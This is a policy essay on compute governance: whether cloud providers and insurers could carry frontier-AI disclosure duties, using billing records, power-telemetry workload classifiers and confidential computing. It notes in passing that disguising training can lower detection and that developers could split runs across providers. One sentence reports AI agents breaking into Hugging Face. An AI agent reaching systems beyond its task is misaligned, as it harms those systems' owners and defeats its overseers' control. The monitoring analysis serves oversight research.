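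The annual defence bill may restrict remote access to advanced chips sooner. The House passed its version in July without comparable restrictions on chips. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed from lawmakers to add three export-control bills to the final text, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Lau and colleagues report that one of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would in its updated form permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. Both chambers still had to pass the package. A ban enacted now would not settle what the words "for an entity" meant in 2023.

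### What chip sellers demand on their own account

Some sellers have already gone further than BIS requires. According to a CNBC report cited in Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, they told neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to drop all Chinese customers if they want to keep buying. Banks call it de-risking when a firm refuses to serve a whole class of customers because checking them costs more than they bring in. A small neocloud may well find it easier to turn away every Chinese company than to trace each one's owners and add up TPP across linked sites.

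Nvidia also wants to know where its chips are. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026) reported that in early November the company required cloud companies in South-East Asia to enrol their chips in a system called Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to be official partners, who get preferential access to new chips. By 1 December Nvidia had announced the requirement for non-American neoclouds generally, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*.

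The location check uses the delay in a chip's communication with servers to estimate which country the chip is in. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips so far, and Nvidia also plans physical inspections, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The system is meant to let BIS verify chips' identity and location in its audits. According to Infobae in early November, however, operators didn't have to share the location with Nvidia or the American government by default. Nvidia hasn't announced a penalty for operators that fail to comply.

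No statute required any of this, but Nvidia acted under heavy political pressure and can enforce its terms by withholding chips, which makes it a gatekeeper in practice. Its location checks address smuggling but not remote rental. A chip located in Kuala Lumpur, where it is supposed to be, may still be running computations for a customer in Shenzhen.

### China's app stores

China has put duties on app stores, which are much closer to the user than cloud providers. Under its rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, app stores must verify that apps that generate such media have completed any required security assessment and filing. They must refuse, suspend or remove an app that breaks the rules. Since September 2025, labelling measures have also required stores to ask developers submitting an app whether it generates content with AI. If it does, the store must examine the developer's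 material on how the app labels that content, which includes both visible notices and hidden data inside the file.

An app store is reasonably well placed to do this. Its staff can open the app, generate a picture and see whether a label appears. They can also look up the filing number, as any user can. But the labels are meant to stop people from mistaking synthetic pictures for real ones, which has little to do with the catastrophic risks that American and European disclosure laws address.

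### Which of these duties yield safety information?

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What the intermediary reports or checks | Safety information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, cluster reports | In force from early 2024 to January 2025 | Location and power of large clusters | None |
| January 2024 proposal | Apparently never final | Foreign customers' identity and large training runs | A little, on how customers protect their models |
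| September 2024 proposal | Lapsed | Large clusters | Test results, but from developers |
| SB 1047, customer checks | Vetoed | Customers' identity, payment and purpose | None |
| Section 744.24 | In force | Customers' ownership and computing power | None |
| Nvidia's location checks | Private requirement | Chips' identity and location | None |
| China's app-store checks | In force | Filings, security assessments and labelling | Whether an assessment exists, not whether it is sound |

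BIS justifies the remote access rule partly by citing dangers that also appear in disclosure laws, such as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). But the rule addresses those dangers by limiting who gets the chips. Even if it works perfectly, BIS could learn that a Chinese company rents 800 H100s in Johor, but not whether the model trained there can help anyone make a weapon.

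The 2024 proposals would have required much more information about safety, but almost all of it would have had to come from developers, who ran the tests. Chinese app stores only have to check that an assessment exists, and no government covered here requires cloud companies to make even that check.

The records that US rules now require are badly suited even to finding a developer that has crossed a compute threshold without disclosing it. They cover data centres abroad, and mainly the Chinese companies that use them, at a scale far below frontier training. A Californian developer that trains its next model on 100,000 chips in Texas will not appear in them.

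## What can a cloud provider see of a customer's AI development?

When a developer rents chips, the company that owns them will know a good deal about the training run even if no law requires it, because it has to bill the developer, keep the machines running and diagnose slow jobs. Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small compute providers and interviewed six providers. They concluded that providers mostly already have the data needed to estimate how much computation a customer uses, and probably enough to tell what kind of work it is.

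| What the provider records | Why it keeps the record | Weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, log-in locations | To open the account and get paid | The customer can falsify much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | To calculate the bill | Very hard to falsify, but shows only what the customer could have computed |
| Network layout, traffic between machines | To find faults and congestion | The customer can change the pattern, probably at some cost in speed |
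| Power draw | To monitor and maintain the cluster | Does not rise in simple proportion to the computing done |
| Data sent into and out of the cluster | To manage traffic and sometimes charge for it | Shows volume and timing, not content |
| How busy each chip is | To improve the service | Only some providers collect it |

None of these records describes the model. In the ordinary course of business, the provider does not learn:

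- what data the developer used for training
- which safety tests it ran, and with what results
- what the model is able to do
- what safeguards the developer has added
- what the developer wants the model for

Much of the information about a customer's AI development is on the provider's disks. But providers generally promise in their contracts that staff won't open customers' data without permission, unless they must do so to keep the cluster healthy or comply with the law. Opening the files might not help much anyway, since inspecting several hundred billion weights doesn't reveal whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Safety tests are also hard to detect from outside, because a model uses the chips in much the same way whether it is answering questions about nerve agents or cooking.

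A cloud provider has almost none of the facts in the summary of catastrophic risk assessments that California requires from large developers. Each provider sees even less if the developer uses several providers or encrypts its data with its own keys.

### A bill for 60 days

Suppose that a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days. The provider can work out from the bill the most computation that the customer could have done. An H100's rated speed is about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common choice for training, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so:

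20,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP

Large training runs fall well short of the chips' rated speed because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. At full rated speed, the total would be just above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. At 40% of that speed, which is more likely, it would be about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half the threshold.

To cross the threshold with this rental alone, the customer would have to sustain more than 97% of the rated speed, which is not realistic. But the provider cannot rule out a crossing from the bill, because it does not show which number format the customer used or whether the model had earlier training. H100s are twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so a developer that trained entirely in that format would need only about 49% utilisation. California's count also includes any training the model had before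 this rental.

| What the customer did with the 20,000 chips | Total for the model | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained one model in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation | 4.1 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, but with half the chips serving users | 2.1 × 10^25 | No |
| Trained one model in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation | 8.2 × 10^25 | No |
| Trained one model in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation | 1.03 × 10^26 | Yes |
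| Continued, in 16-bit arithmetic at 40%, a model that already had 6 × 10^25 | 1.01 × 10^26 | Yes |

The provider does not know how many operations have gone into a particular model since its training began, but it could measure some of them. AI chips contain counters that record how many instructions they execute, although reading these counters may require a tool from the chip maker. Heim and colleagues think providers would have to disclose in their terms of service that they read them. For any earlier training elsewhere, the provider would need the developer's word or another provider's records.

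The same bill is much more useful for checking against the European Union's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. If the customer trained a single model, it would have to run the chips at less than a tenth of their rated speed to stay under that threshold.

Billing records are also useful for ruling customers out. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren et al., 2025) cites 16,384 H100s and 54 days for the training of Meta's Llama 3 405B. Even at the chips' full 16-bit speed, that is 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below California's threshold. A provider could rule out such a customer without further checks if it knew that the training used 16-bit arithmetic and started from scratch.

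### One job or many?

The bill doesn't show whether the 20,000 chips were used for one model or twenty. A provider knows which machines each customer rents, but usually not how many jobs run on them. Jiang and colleagues, some of whom work at Huawei Cloud, built a system that works out the number of jobs from network traffic alone. They wanted to diagnose slow training jobs without asking customers for confidential details.

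The system examines about a minute of traffic. Chips that exchange data must belong to the same job, so it puts them in one group. Traffic inside a machine never reaches the network switches, so the system then merges any groups that occupy exactly the same set of machines. On a cluster of 2,880 chips, it identified 19 training jobs, which the researchers confirmed with the internal teams that ran them. Each training step ends with a burst of traffic as the chips combine their results. The system could use these bursts to reconstruct the timing of a job on 1,024 chips to within 0.3%.

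This could show a provider whether its customer's chips were all working together, though not how many operations they performed. Jiang and colleagues looked for training jobs on a platform built for training and did not test whether the system could tell training from other work.

### Training or serving?

Workload classification is the attempt to infer from patterns of use whether a job is training a model or serving one (running a finished model for users). The two involve different computation. Training runs a batch of data through the model, calculates how each weight contributed to the errors, and updates the weights. Serving needs only the first step, and the second alone takes about twice as much computation as the first.

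Large training runs also synchronise thousands of chips, so the cluster's power draw rises and falls about once a second. When a model serves users, requests arrive irregularly and the pattern is less regular. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centres, in which the synchronised peaks of training left about 3% of power capacity spare, compared with about 21% for serving.

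Four experiments from 2026 tested how well a classifier can use such differences. Nvidia's chips already report their own power, temperature, memory use and similar readings, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) sampled nine of these once a second. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around a chip's power cables, which takes millions of readings a second and does not depend on the operator's software. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a single meter for a whole data centre. The most recent experiment, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), used a detector that learned only what the operator's declared work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else.

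| Experiment | Data | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, with up to eight chips at a time | 98.2% accuracy; 3.06% of other work wrongly flagged as training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings from one H200 | 97% accuracy in separating training, serving and non-AI work, on AI models new to the classifier |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power readings in five-minute windows | At least 96% of undisguised training detected, with false alarms in 1% of windows |
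| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 | All 188 test episodes of hidden training detected; one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work |

These are good results on small or artificial problems. The largest set-up with real hardware had eight chips, while the customer in the billing example has 20,000. The researchers also ran the workloads themselves, and Heim and colleagues had warned of earlier classifiers that such data may be more uniform than real customers' workloads. When operators tried to disguise training, detection stayed high in most tests but fell considerably in the hardest ones, and the disguises usually made training slower or less efficient.

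Some legitimate work can look like training because it repeats the same steps in a regular rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues mention two examples, large batches of evaluations and servers that only read users' prompts. A developer that ran unusually thorough safety tests might therefore set off the alarm. Kimpson's detector has a different weakness, which is that it needs a complete recording of the declared work. When the recording left out periods in which the chip was idle, the detector signaled an alarm during 99.97% of the idle time.

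### What false alarms would mean

About 62% of Rahman and Tajdari's runs were training, so nearly all of their classifier's alarms were correct. But most cloud customers are not training models. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 customers once each, and ten of them are training large models. At the same error rates, the classifier would probably flag all ten, but also about 30 of the other 990, so about three out of four alarms would be false.

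The provider can avoid most false alarms by checking its billing records before it runs the classifier. If only 20 customers have rented enough chips to come near a threshold, and ten of those are training, the expected number of false alarms falls to 0.3. Heim and colleagues propose roughly this order: select customers by the scale of their hardware, ask them what they are doing, run the classifier, and follow up on doubtful cases. They thought even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

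Continuous monitoring makes the problem worse because every new reading is another chance for error. A rate of one false alarm per 8.8 hours for a single chip would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour across 20,000 separately monitored chips. But one alarm is far too few to estimate a rate from, and a provider could pool the readings of chips that work on the same job.

Kimpson and colleagues show how longer monitoring can help. Their test adds up the evidence from successive five-minute windows and raises an alarm only when the total would be very unlikely for a data centre without a large training run. They designed it to give at most one false alarm per thousand such data centres, however long the monitoring lasts. In simulation, it gave three false alarms in 2,000 such data centres after a day. The guarantee assumes that errors in different windows are independent, which may not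 hold in a real data centre where the same harmless job runs for weeks.

Even a correct alarm reveals only that the customer is training something, and that may become less informative. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that developers now gain more from fine-tuning and from extra computation while a model is in use, so the distinction between training and serving may stop being a reliable basis for regulation.

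### Proving one claim without revealing the model

Confidential computing could let a developer prove a specific fact about its model without revealing the model. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of a chip's memory that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the hardware also produces attestations, signed statements that identify the software it has loaded. Anyone can check the signature against the chip maker's records.

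Suppose that a developer claims its model scores below 20% on a test of weapons knowledge. The developer wants to keep the weights secret, and the evaluator wants to keep the questions secret. A check could work like this:

1. They agree on a short program that puts the questions to the model and outputs only the score.
2. A cloud machine loads the program, and its hardware signs a statement that identifies it.
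3. Both sides verify the statement, then send the weights and the questions in encrypted form.
4. The program runs the test and releases the score, with a signature to show where it came from.

The cloud provider owns the machine but sees neither the weights nor the questions. It could pass the signed score to a regulator, who would not have to trust the provider or the developer to report it accurately.

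According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. Speed is no longer a serious obstacle to such tests. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of less than 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can also encrypt the links between chips, so a model too big for one chip can stay protected.

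Claims about training are harder to prove. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), full-scale training inside the more widely available protected processors is often impractical. Its method runs the heavy computation on ordinary AI chips and uses a small protected processor to recompute a random sample of their results. This proves that the developer used a particular technique to protect the privacy of people in the training data, but it does not prove that a frontier model is safe.

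*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that the low-overhead designs also give up some resistance to physical attack. This matters most when a developer runs the check in its own data centre, where its staff can get at the hardware. An independent cloud provider could help by keeping the machine in a building the developer doesn't control.

A signed score also applies only to the weights that the program received. To connect it to a model on the market, the developer would have to show that the model has the same weights, for example by publishing a digital fingerprint of them. The score can't show whether the developer ran other tests and did not report the worst result. To rule that out, someone would have to account for everything the chips did. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposed system that might be able to prove that certain operations did not take place, but its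 design is still at an early stage.

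## How would a disclosure duty on cloud providers work?

The two most detailed proposals for regulating cloud providers start from billing records. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, co-wrote both. Neither is law anywhere, and neither would require a provider to vouch for the safety of a customer's model.

### The Egan and Heim scheme

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Janet Egan and Heim proposed that American providers identify any customer whose use of computing power passes a threshold. They suggested initially setting the threshold near the amount used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, and letting the Department of Commerce revise it with industry. They expected the initial threshold to cover only a handful of models.

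The provider would ask such a customer for proof of incorporation and the names of its directors and board members. It would also collect the birth dates, nationalities and home addresses of key staff and of the people who ultimately own or control the company. It would check the answers against official registries, ask for a general description of the project, and look into anyone the customer sublet the chips to. Afterwards it would watch for large changes. If a customer had said it would serve a finished model, but its usage began to look like training, the provider would reassess the customer.

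Most of this information would stay in the provider's files. The provider would report only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile defined by the government. Egan and Heim suggested several signs of high risk, including being on a US sanctions list, having strong links to a country of concern, and receiving money from an unclear source. Another was requesting far more compute than the current leading models needed. That sign would apply to any developer that tried to train the next generation of models, including reputable ones, and it is the part of the scheme closest to a disclosure duty about AI development.

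The government could order a provider to pause or stop service to a customer that broke the rules, and could also penalise providers. Egan and Heim thought the penalties had to be substantial because of the experience with banks. From 1972 to 1985, American regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. Then the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reports from banks rose sharply. Evasion also rose, as customers split large transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold.

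### Four roles for providers

In 2024, Heim and colleagues extended the idea from customer checks to four roles for cloud providers, and from training to the large-scale use of finished models.

| Role | What the provider would do | Feasibility, as they judged it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models, data and buildings from theft and attack | Adequate against opportunistic attackers, not against well-resourced experts |
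| Record keeper | Keep high-level data on customers and their usage | High, because providers already do it |
| Verifier | Check the customer's identity, the type of work and the amount of compute | Likely for large workloads, but not for details such as which safety tests the customer ran |
| Enforcer | Restrict or end access for customers that break the rules | High for a whole account; impossible for a single model unless the provider looks at the customer's code or data |

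In one arrangement Heim and colleagues described, a developer tells its cloud provider how it will use the provider's chips, for example to train several small models rather than one large one. The provider compares this with its own records and flags any mismatch. The government would then receive mainly reports of suspected violations rather than a constant stream of data on every customer. Heim and colleagues also wanted oversight of the providers through spot checks, a register of advanced chip sales, and perhaps licences.

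Several later proposals rely more heavily on denying access to compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have providers log all usage under verified identities and refuse unverified customers any compute above a threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would let providers turn away firms without a licence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would reserve the newest chips for developers that submit to oversight.

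### A duty to report

Suppose a developer called Larch rents 20,000 H100s for five months from a cloud company called Basalt. Larch has $600 million in yearly revenue, so it becomes a large frontier developer under California's law when it starts training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It later leaves an embarrassing test result out of its risk assessment.

Under a duty to report, Basalt must notify a regulator of large training runs. Egan and Heim suggested that providers set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. When Basalt's warnings go off depends on how the law converts chip-hours into FLOP:

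| Share of 10^26 FLOP | Days of rental, at a realistic 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second per chip | Days of rental, at the full rated 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72 | 29 |
| 80% | 116 | 47 |
| 100% | 145 | 58 |

If the law assumed full speed, Basalt would report Larch nearly three months before Larch was likely to cross the threshold. Basalt would know about the order from the start, because customers usually negotiate purchases of this size with sales staff, but it would not know how Larch planned to divide the chips. Egan and Heim noted that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run, because developers also run experiments. On that estimate, Larch's five months might produce a model trained with only 2.6 to 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, well under California's threshold.

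The regulator would learn Larch's name, the dates and the approximate scale, but nothing about the omitted test. If Larch had never published a framework, the regulator would have a reason to ask why.

No legislature has settled who would be liable for a false report, but each company could sensibly be liable for what it knows. Basalt would be liable for its own chip counts and any identity checks it skipped, and Larch for lies about its owners or plans. The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal made this division harder because it also covered customers' security practices. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected providers to rely on what customers told them about those practices.

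*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Executive Order 14110 as evidence that reporting by cloud providers is feasible, but concedes that nobody has tested how accurate the reports would be if a customer tried to deceive its provider. Even the feasibility claim is slightly overstated, because the government collected reports on large clusters but never collected any on customers' training runs.

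### A duty to relay

Under a duty to relay, Larch gives Basalt its framework or risk assessment, and Basalt forwards it to the regulator. Neither of Heim's proposals is built around this duty, presumably because it would add little. California already makes large developers put their frameworks online, where the regulator can download them. A relay would give the regulator new information only if the document was confidential, or if Larch was a foreign company that ignored the regulator's letters.

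A confidential risk assessment is also the document Larch would least want its cloud provider, Basalt, to read, especially if Basalt develops its own models. Larch could encrypt the file so that only the regulator could open it, and Basalt would still hold a dated copy. But the regulator could date and store the file just as well if Larch sent it directly.

The regulator would learn only what Larch had chosen to write. Larch would be liable for leaving out the test, and Basalt only for losing, delaying or altering the file. The law would have to state this explicitly. Otherwise, Larch might argue that a false statement to a supplier is not a false statement to the government, and Basalt's lawyers might insist on reviewing everything before forwarding it.

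### A duty to refuse

Under a duty to refuse, Basalt may not switch on the chips until it has confirmed that Larch has filed. Heim and colleagues described a version in which the developer must prove that it has notified the government of a large training run. Allison and Triolo suggested a lighter version for foreign developers, who would report to their own governments. American cloud companies would confirm that the developers had reported, but would not routinely send sensitive details to Washington.

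For Larch, it could work like this:

1. Larch sends the regulator its framework and a notice of the planned training run.
2. The regulator checks that the filing is complete and issues a receipt number.
3. Basalt looks up the number in the regulator's register.
4. Basalt records the check and starts the service.

Basalt never reads the filing. It would be liable for supplying chips without a valid receipt, and Larch would be liable for anything false in the filing. Van Loo (2020) found in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* that large American companies are already liable under environmental, employment, consumer protection and other laws if they fail to police third parties.

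Refusal would hurt Larch much more than a fine. At $3 an hour each, 20,000 reserved but idle chips cost $1.44 million a day, which is more than California's maximum penalty for a violation. Larch would therefore file promptly. But an error in the register or a slow official would cost it just as much, so the regulator would need a strict deadline and Larch would need a quick way to appeal.

The regulator would learn that each of Basalt's customers above the threshold had filed, and what the filings contained. It would not learn about the omitted test, which Larch had not yet run when training began. A second check before release would be better timed, but Basalt would struggle to enforce it. Larch could rent chips to serve an older model and then load the new one onto them, and Basalt could not detect the switch without looking at Larch's data.

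### Who rents, and from whom

A disclosure duty on cloud providers works best when the provider and the developer are separate companies. Heim and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the provider and the developer of frontier AI were often the same company.

| Arrangement | Examples in 2024 | Problem with relying on the provider |
|---|---|---|
| The developer uses its own data centres | Google, Meta | The company would report on itself |
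| The developer rents from a close partner | OpenAI from Microsoft; Anthropic from Amazon and Google | The provider gains when the developer succeeds |
| The developer rents from an unconnected company | Larch from Basalt, in the example | The provider may lose a large customer |

These ties can change quickly. Mid-2025 research by the consultancy Copenhagen Economics (2025) found that the number of providers was growing, with specialised new ones among them, and that developers frequently used several. A provider outside these ties is less likely to have a stake in a developer's success. But when a developer rents from several providers, each sees a smaller part of its work, and a customer that one provider turns away can try another.

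Google has conflicting interests even when it rents compute to another developer. It supplies Anthropic with compute and develops models that compete with Anthropic's. A duty to ask customers about their training plans would give it a lawful reason to collect a rival's secrets. As Anthropic's partner, it might also prefer not to report something that could delay Anthropic's next model.

Heim and colleagues worried most about collusion, because closely linked companies both profit from rapid progress, which gives them unusually strong incentives to file false reports together. They suggested extra outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme, and rules to keep providers independent of their customers. For companies with their own data centres, they thought regulators might need to inspect them directly. With no separate provider to report on it, the developer would then be under an ordinary disclosure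 duty. A register of chip sales would give inspectors at least one figure that did not come from the company.

Independent providers also have reasons to overlook problems. Issues in Science and Technology's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS) brings in 66% of Amazon's profits. Not all of that comes from AI, but a company so dependent on its cloud business will hesitate to offend one of its largest customers.

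A developer might also split a training run among providers so that none saw enough to report. Heim and colleagues thought this impractical because a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. With a threshold just above current models, they reasoned, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it with each one. That may be true of the largest runs, but Larch is barely over the threshold and would need only two. To detect splitting, providers could use cryptographic methods to compare customer lists, revealing only the names they have in common. American competition law may restrict such exchanges between rivals, so Egan and Heim asked for official guidance on what it allows.

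### Confidentiality and government access

Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that a law requiring cloud providers to break confidentiality promises to customers could violate the US Constitution. Forcing a provider to hand over encrypted data might be an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. Lu also considers code a form of expression, so forcing a provider to write decryption tools would probably be compelled speech under the First Amendment.

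Lu objects much less to requiring providers to report objective figures, such as the amount of processing power or the length of a training run. American courts give weaker protection to information that people voluntarily share with a company, and a provider needs to know a customer's chip-hours to bill for them. Requiring providers to report subjective judgments is more doubtful. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft told providers to flag models whose capabilities could help hackers, but didn't explain who would assess those capabilities or how.

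Basalt could probably avoid crossing Lu's line by reporting only counts and dates, forwarding sealed files, and checking receipts. This would answer the constitutional objection but give the regulator very little safety information, because the facts that are easiest to demand lawfully reveal the least about what the model can do.

Foreign customers have other reasons to worry. In 2022 the US government ordered Microsoft under its foreign intelligence powers to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts, according to Heim and colleagues. In a report to President Macron described by Allison and Triolo, French AI experts raised concerns about trade secrets under the planned American rules and warned that the rules could strengthen American dominance. Developers might more readily accept reporting to their own governments, but those governments would first have to agree on what to share.

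Without any checks, though, the authorities depend on luck to find out who is using restricted chips. According to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology, Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips remotely through AWS. This came out only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

### Competitors, foreign data centres and released models

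A duty to refuse could give large cloud companies more power over customers that already find it hard to leave. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* describes an AI start-up that builds its product on AWS with free credits, then finds that some of the models it wants are unavailable there and that AWS charges a fee to move its data out. Heim and colleagues expected only a limited effect on competition, because the duties would cover few providers and only very large workloads. But customers with very large workloads are the most likely to be a provider's rivals.

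Leaving the provider no discretion would help more. If the regulator issues the receipt and Basalt can only look it up, Basalt cannot use safety as a pretext for turning Larch away. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) pairs customer checks with rules on moving data between providers. Those rules would make it easier for a customer to leave after an unfair refusal.

A developer could also avoid the duty by training abroad. Egan and Heim cited an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, enough for a large training run by 2023 standards, though only a minority held AI chips. Heim and colleagues suggested that the United States and its allies could press other countries to adopt similar rules by denying advanced chips to those that refused, at some risk to the American chip industry. A duty on the developer itself is harder to escape by moving if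 it covers every model on the market, as the European Union's does.

*Beyond Training* reports the argument that highly capable models with published weights make control through compute partly obsolete, because people can use them without depending on a few cloud companies. This is a good objection to duties that begin after release, but a duty that begins with training would apply while the developer could still decide not to publish the weights.

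*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) also proposes that providers watch for heavy use of finished models. They would report a customer that used far more compute to run a model than was used to train it, unless the customer was authorised or trusted. This might reveal an enormous secret project, but it could also flag a popular chatbot, so the rule's effect would depend a good deal on who counted as trusted.

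### Kraakman's conditions

Kraakman had in mind gatekeepers who are not the main beneficiaries of the misconduct, so a cloud company that has invested in the developer is poorly suited to the role. An independent provider such as Basalt may suit it, depending on whether the law requires the provider to confirm that a developer has filed or to judge whether the filing is true.

| Condition | Confirming that a filing exists | Judging whether it is true |
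|---|---|---|
| Penalties on the developer cannot deter serious misconduct | Mostly not met, since regulators can find and fine a well-known developer | Often met, because a developer may expect nobody to notice |
| The provider has too little reason of its own to act | Met | Met |
| The provider can and will prevent the misconduct reliably | Partly met, but not if the developer has its own data centres or trains abroad | Not met |
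| The law can get the provider to detect it at reasonable cost | Met | Not met without access to the customer's data |

The simple check would be most useful against developers that regulators have never heard of or can't easily fine, such as a new company or a foreign one that rents chips in the United States. The test Larch omitted is a better reason to involve a gatekeeper, but the gatekeeper would have to be able to insist on seeing the results.

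## Could insurers carry disclosure duties?

Unlike a cloud company, an insurer can insist on seeing a developer's test results, because it can refuse to cover a developer that won't answer its questions. So far, though, insurers have put very little money at risk on frontier AI, and they keep what they learn private unless another rule requires disclosure.

### What an applicant has to tell

Insurance underwriters decide whether to accept a risk, at what price and on what terms, usually starting with an application form. According to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), they now ask AI companies for evaluation results, records of bias tests, procedures for human oversight, and model cards (short descriptions of a model). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* advised insurers to ask whether a named person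 is accountable for each autonomous system, and what stops an agent from reaching data outside its task.

In some countries an applicant must also volunteer information that the insurer hasn't asked for. The UK Insurance Act 2015 requires a business to make a "fair presentation of the risk", which means disclosing every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to alert a prudent insurer that it needs to ask more. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's decision to take the risk or the terms it would offer. The duty covers what senior managers know and what a reasonable search would have revealed, so a developer can't justify withholding bad results by saying that only its safety team knew about them.

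Suppose Larch, the developer that left an embarrassing test out of its risk assessment, buys $100 million of cover in London for $2 million a year and leaves the test out of its insurance application too. One of its models then causes $100 million of damage, and the insurer discovers the omission. How much the insurer owes depends on why Larch left the test out and what the insurer would have done if it had known.

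| Larch's omission | What the insurer would have done | What the insurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate or reckless | Refused, or offered different terms | Nothing, and it keeps the premium |
| Careless or innocent | Refused to cover Larch | Nothing, but it returns the premium |
| Careless or innocent | Charged $5 million | $40 million, because Larch paid two-fifths of the proper price |
| Careless or innocent | Excluded this kind of accident | Nothing for this accident, though the rest of the policy stands |

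Larch would lose at least $60 million, compared with a maximum penalty of $1 million under California's disclosure law. But it loses this money only if there is an accident. The insurer also has the most reason to look for the missing test after an accident, since finding it could save the insurer the whole claim. Before an accident, a search costs the insurer money and may drive away a customer.

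An applicant's answers can also cause trouble even if they were true when given. A lawyer explains in Help Net Security that if a policy incorporates the answers, they can become warranties, promises that an insurer may rely on to deny a claim. A developer that wrote "a person reviews every action our agents take" could have a claim denied if its staff later stopped reviewing every action. Its lawyers will therefore prefer vaguer answers, as they do in a published framework, though an underwriter can send a vague answer back.

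The duty to disclose largely ends when the policy starts and returns at renewal, usually a year later. A frontier developer may release several models in between. Insurers in other industries address this by monitoring customers during the policy. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, mentions nuclear power plant inspections and devices that record how people drive. Insurers can also set each customer's price individually, leave the customer to pay part of any loss, or make cover conditional on safety practices.

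### Getting the information out of the insurer's files

An insurer has its own reasons to keep this information secret. Its customers expect confidentiality, and knowing their risks gives it an advantage over other insurers. American insurers generally have to file their standard policy wording with state regulators, so outsiders can find out which losses insurers want to exclude, but not what a particular developer said in its application.

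A legislature that wanted more could require an insurer to do one of several things:

- **Certify the cover.** The insurer confirms that a policy exists and how much it would pay. This is cheap, but says nothing about the model except that somebody was willing to insure it.
- **Report a refusal.** The insurer tells the regulator when it refuses, cancels or restricts cover for safety reasons, and gives the reasons. The European Union already requires something similar of the authorised representative who resigns over a developer's breach.
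- **Hand over the file.** The insurer sends the application and any inspection reports to the regulator in confidence.

Requiring insurers to report refusals looks the most promising, because the reports would help a regulator decide which developers to examine without giving it a lot of trade secrets to read. The reasons for each refusal would matter, since some have other causes, such as a shortage of cover. But where insurance is optional, a developer with bad results could avoid both the refusal and the report by not applying. If insurers had to send the regulator the whole application file, applicants would write it with the regulator in mind. Either rule seems unlikely to work well unless developers have to buy the insurance.

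### What insurers would cover in late 2026

Many insurers are now trying to cover less AI risk. A commercial general liability policy pays when a business injures someone or damages their property, and for some other claims, such as defamation. In January 2026, Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts much of the standard American policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, the broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Another removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury, and a third concerns injuries and damage caused by a company's products or finished work.

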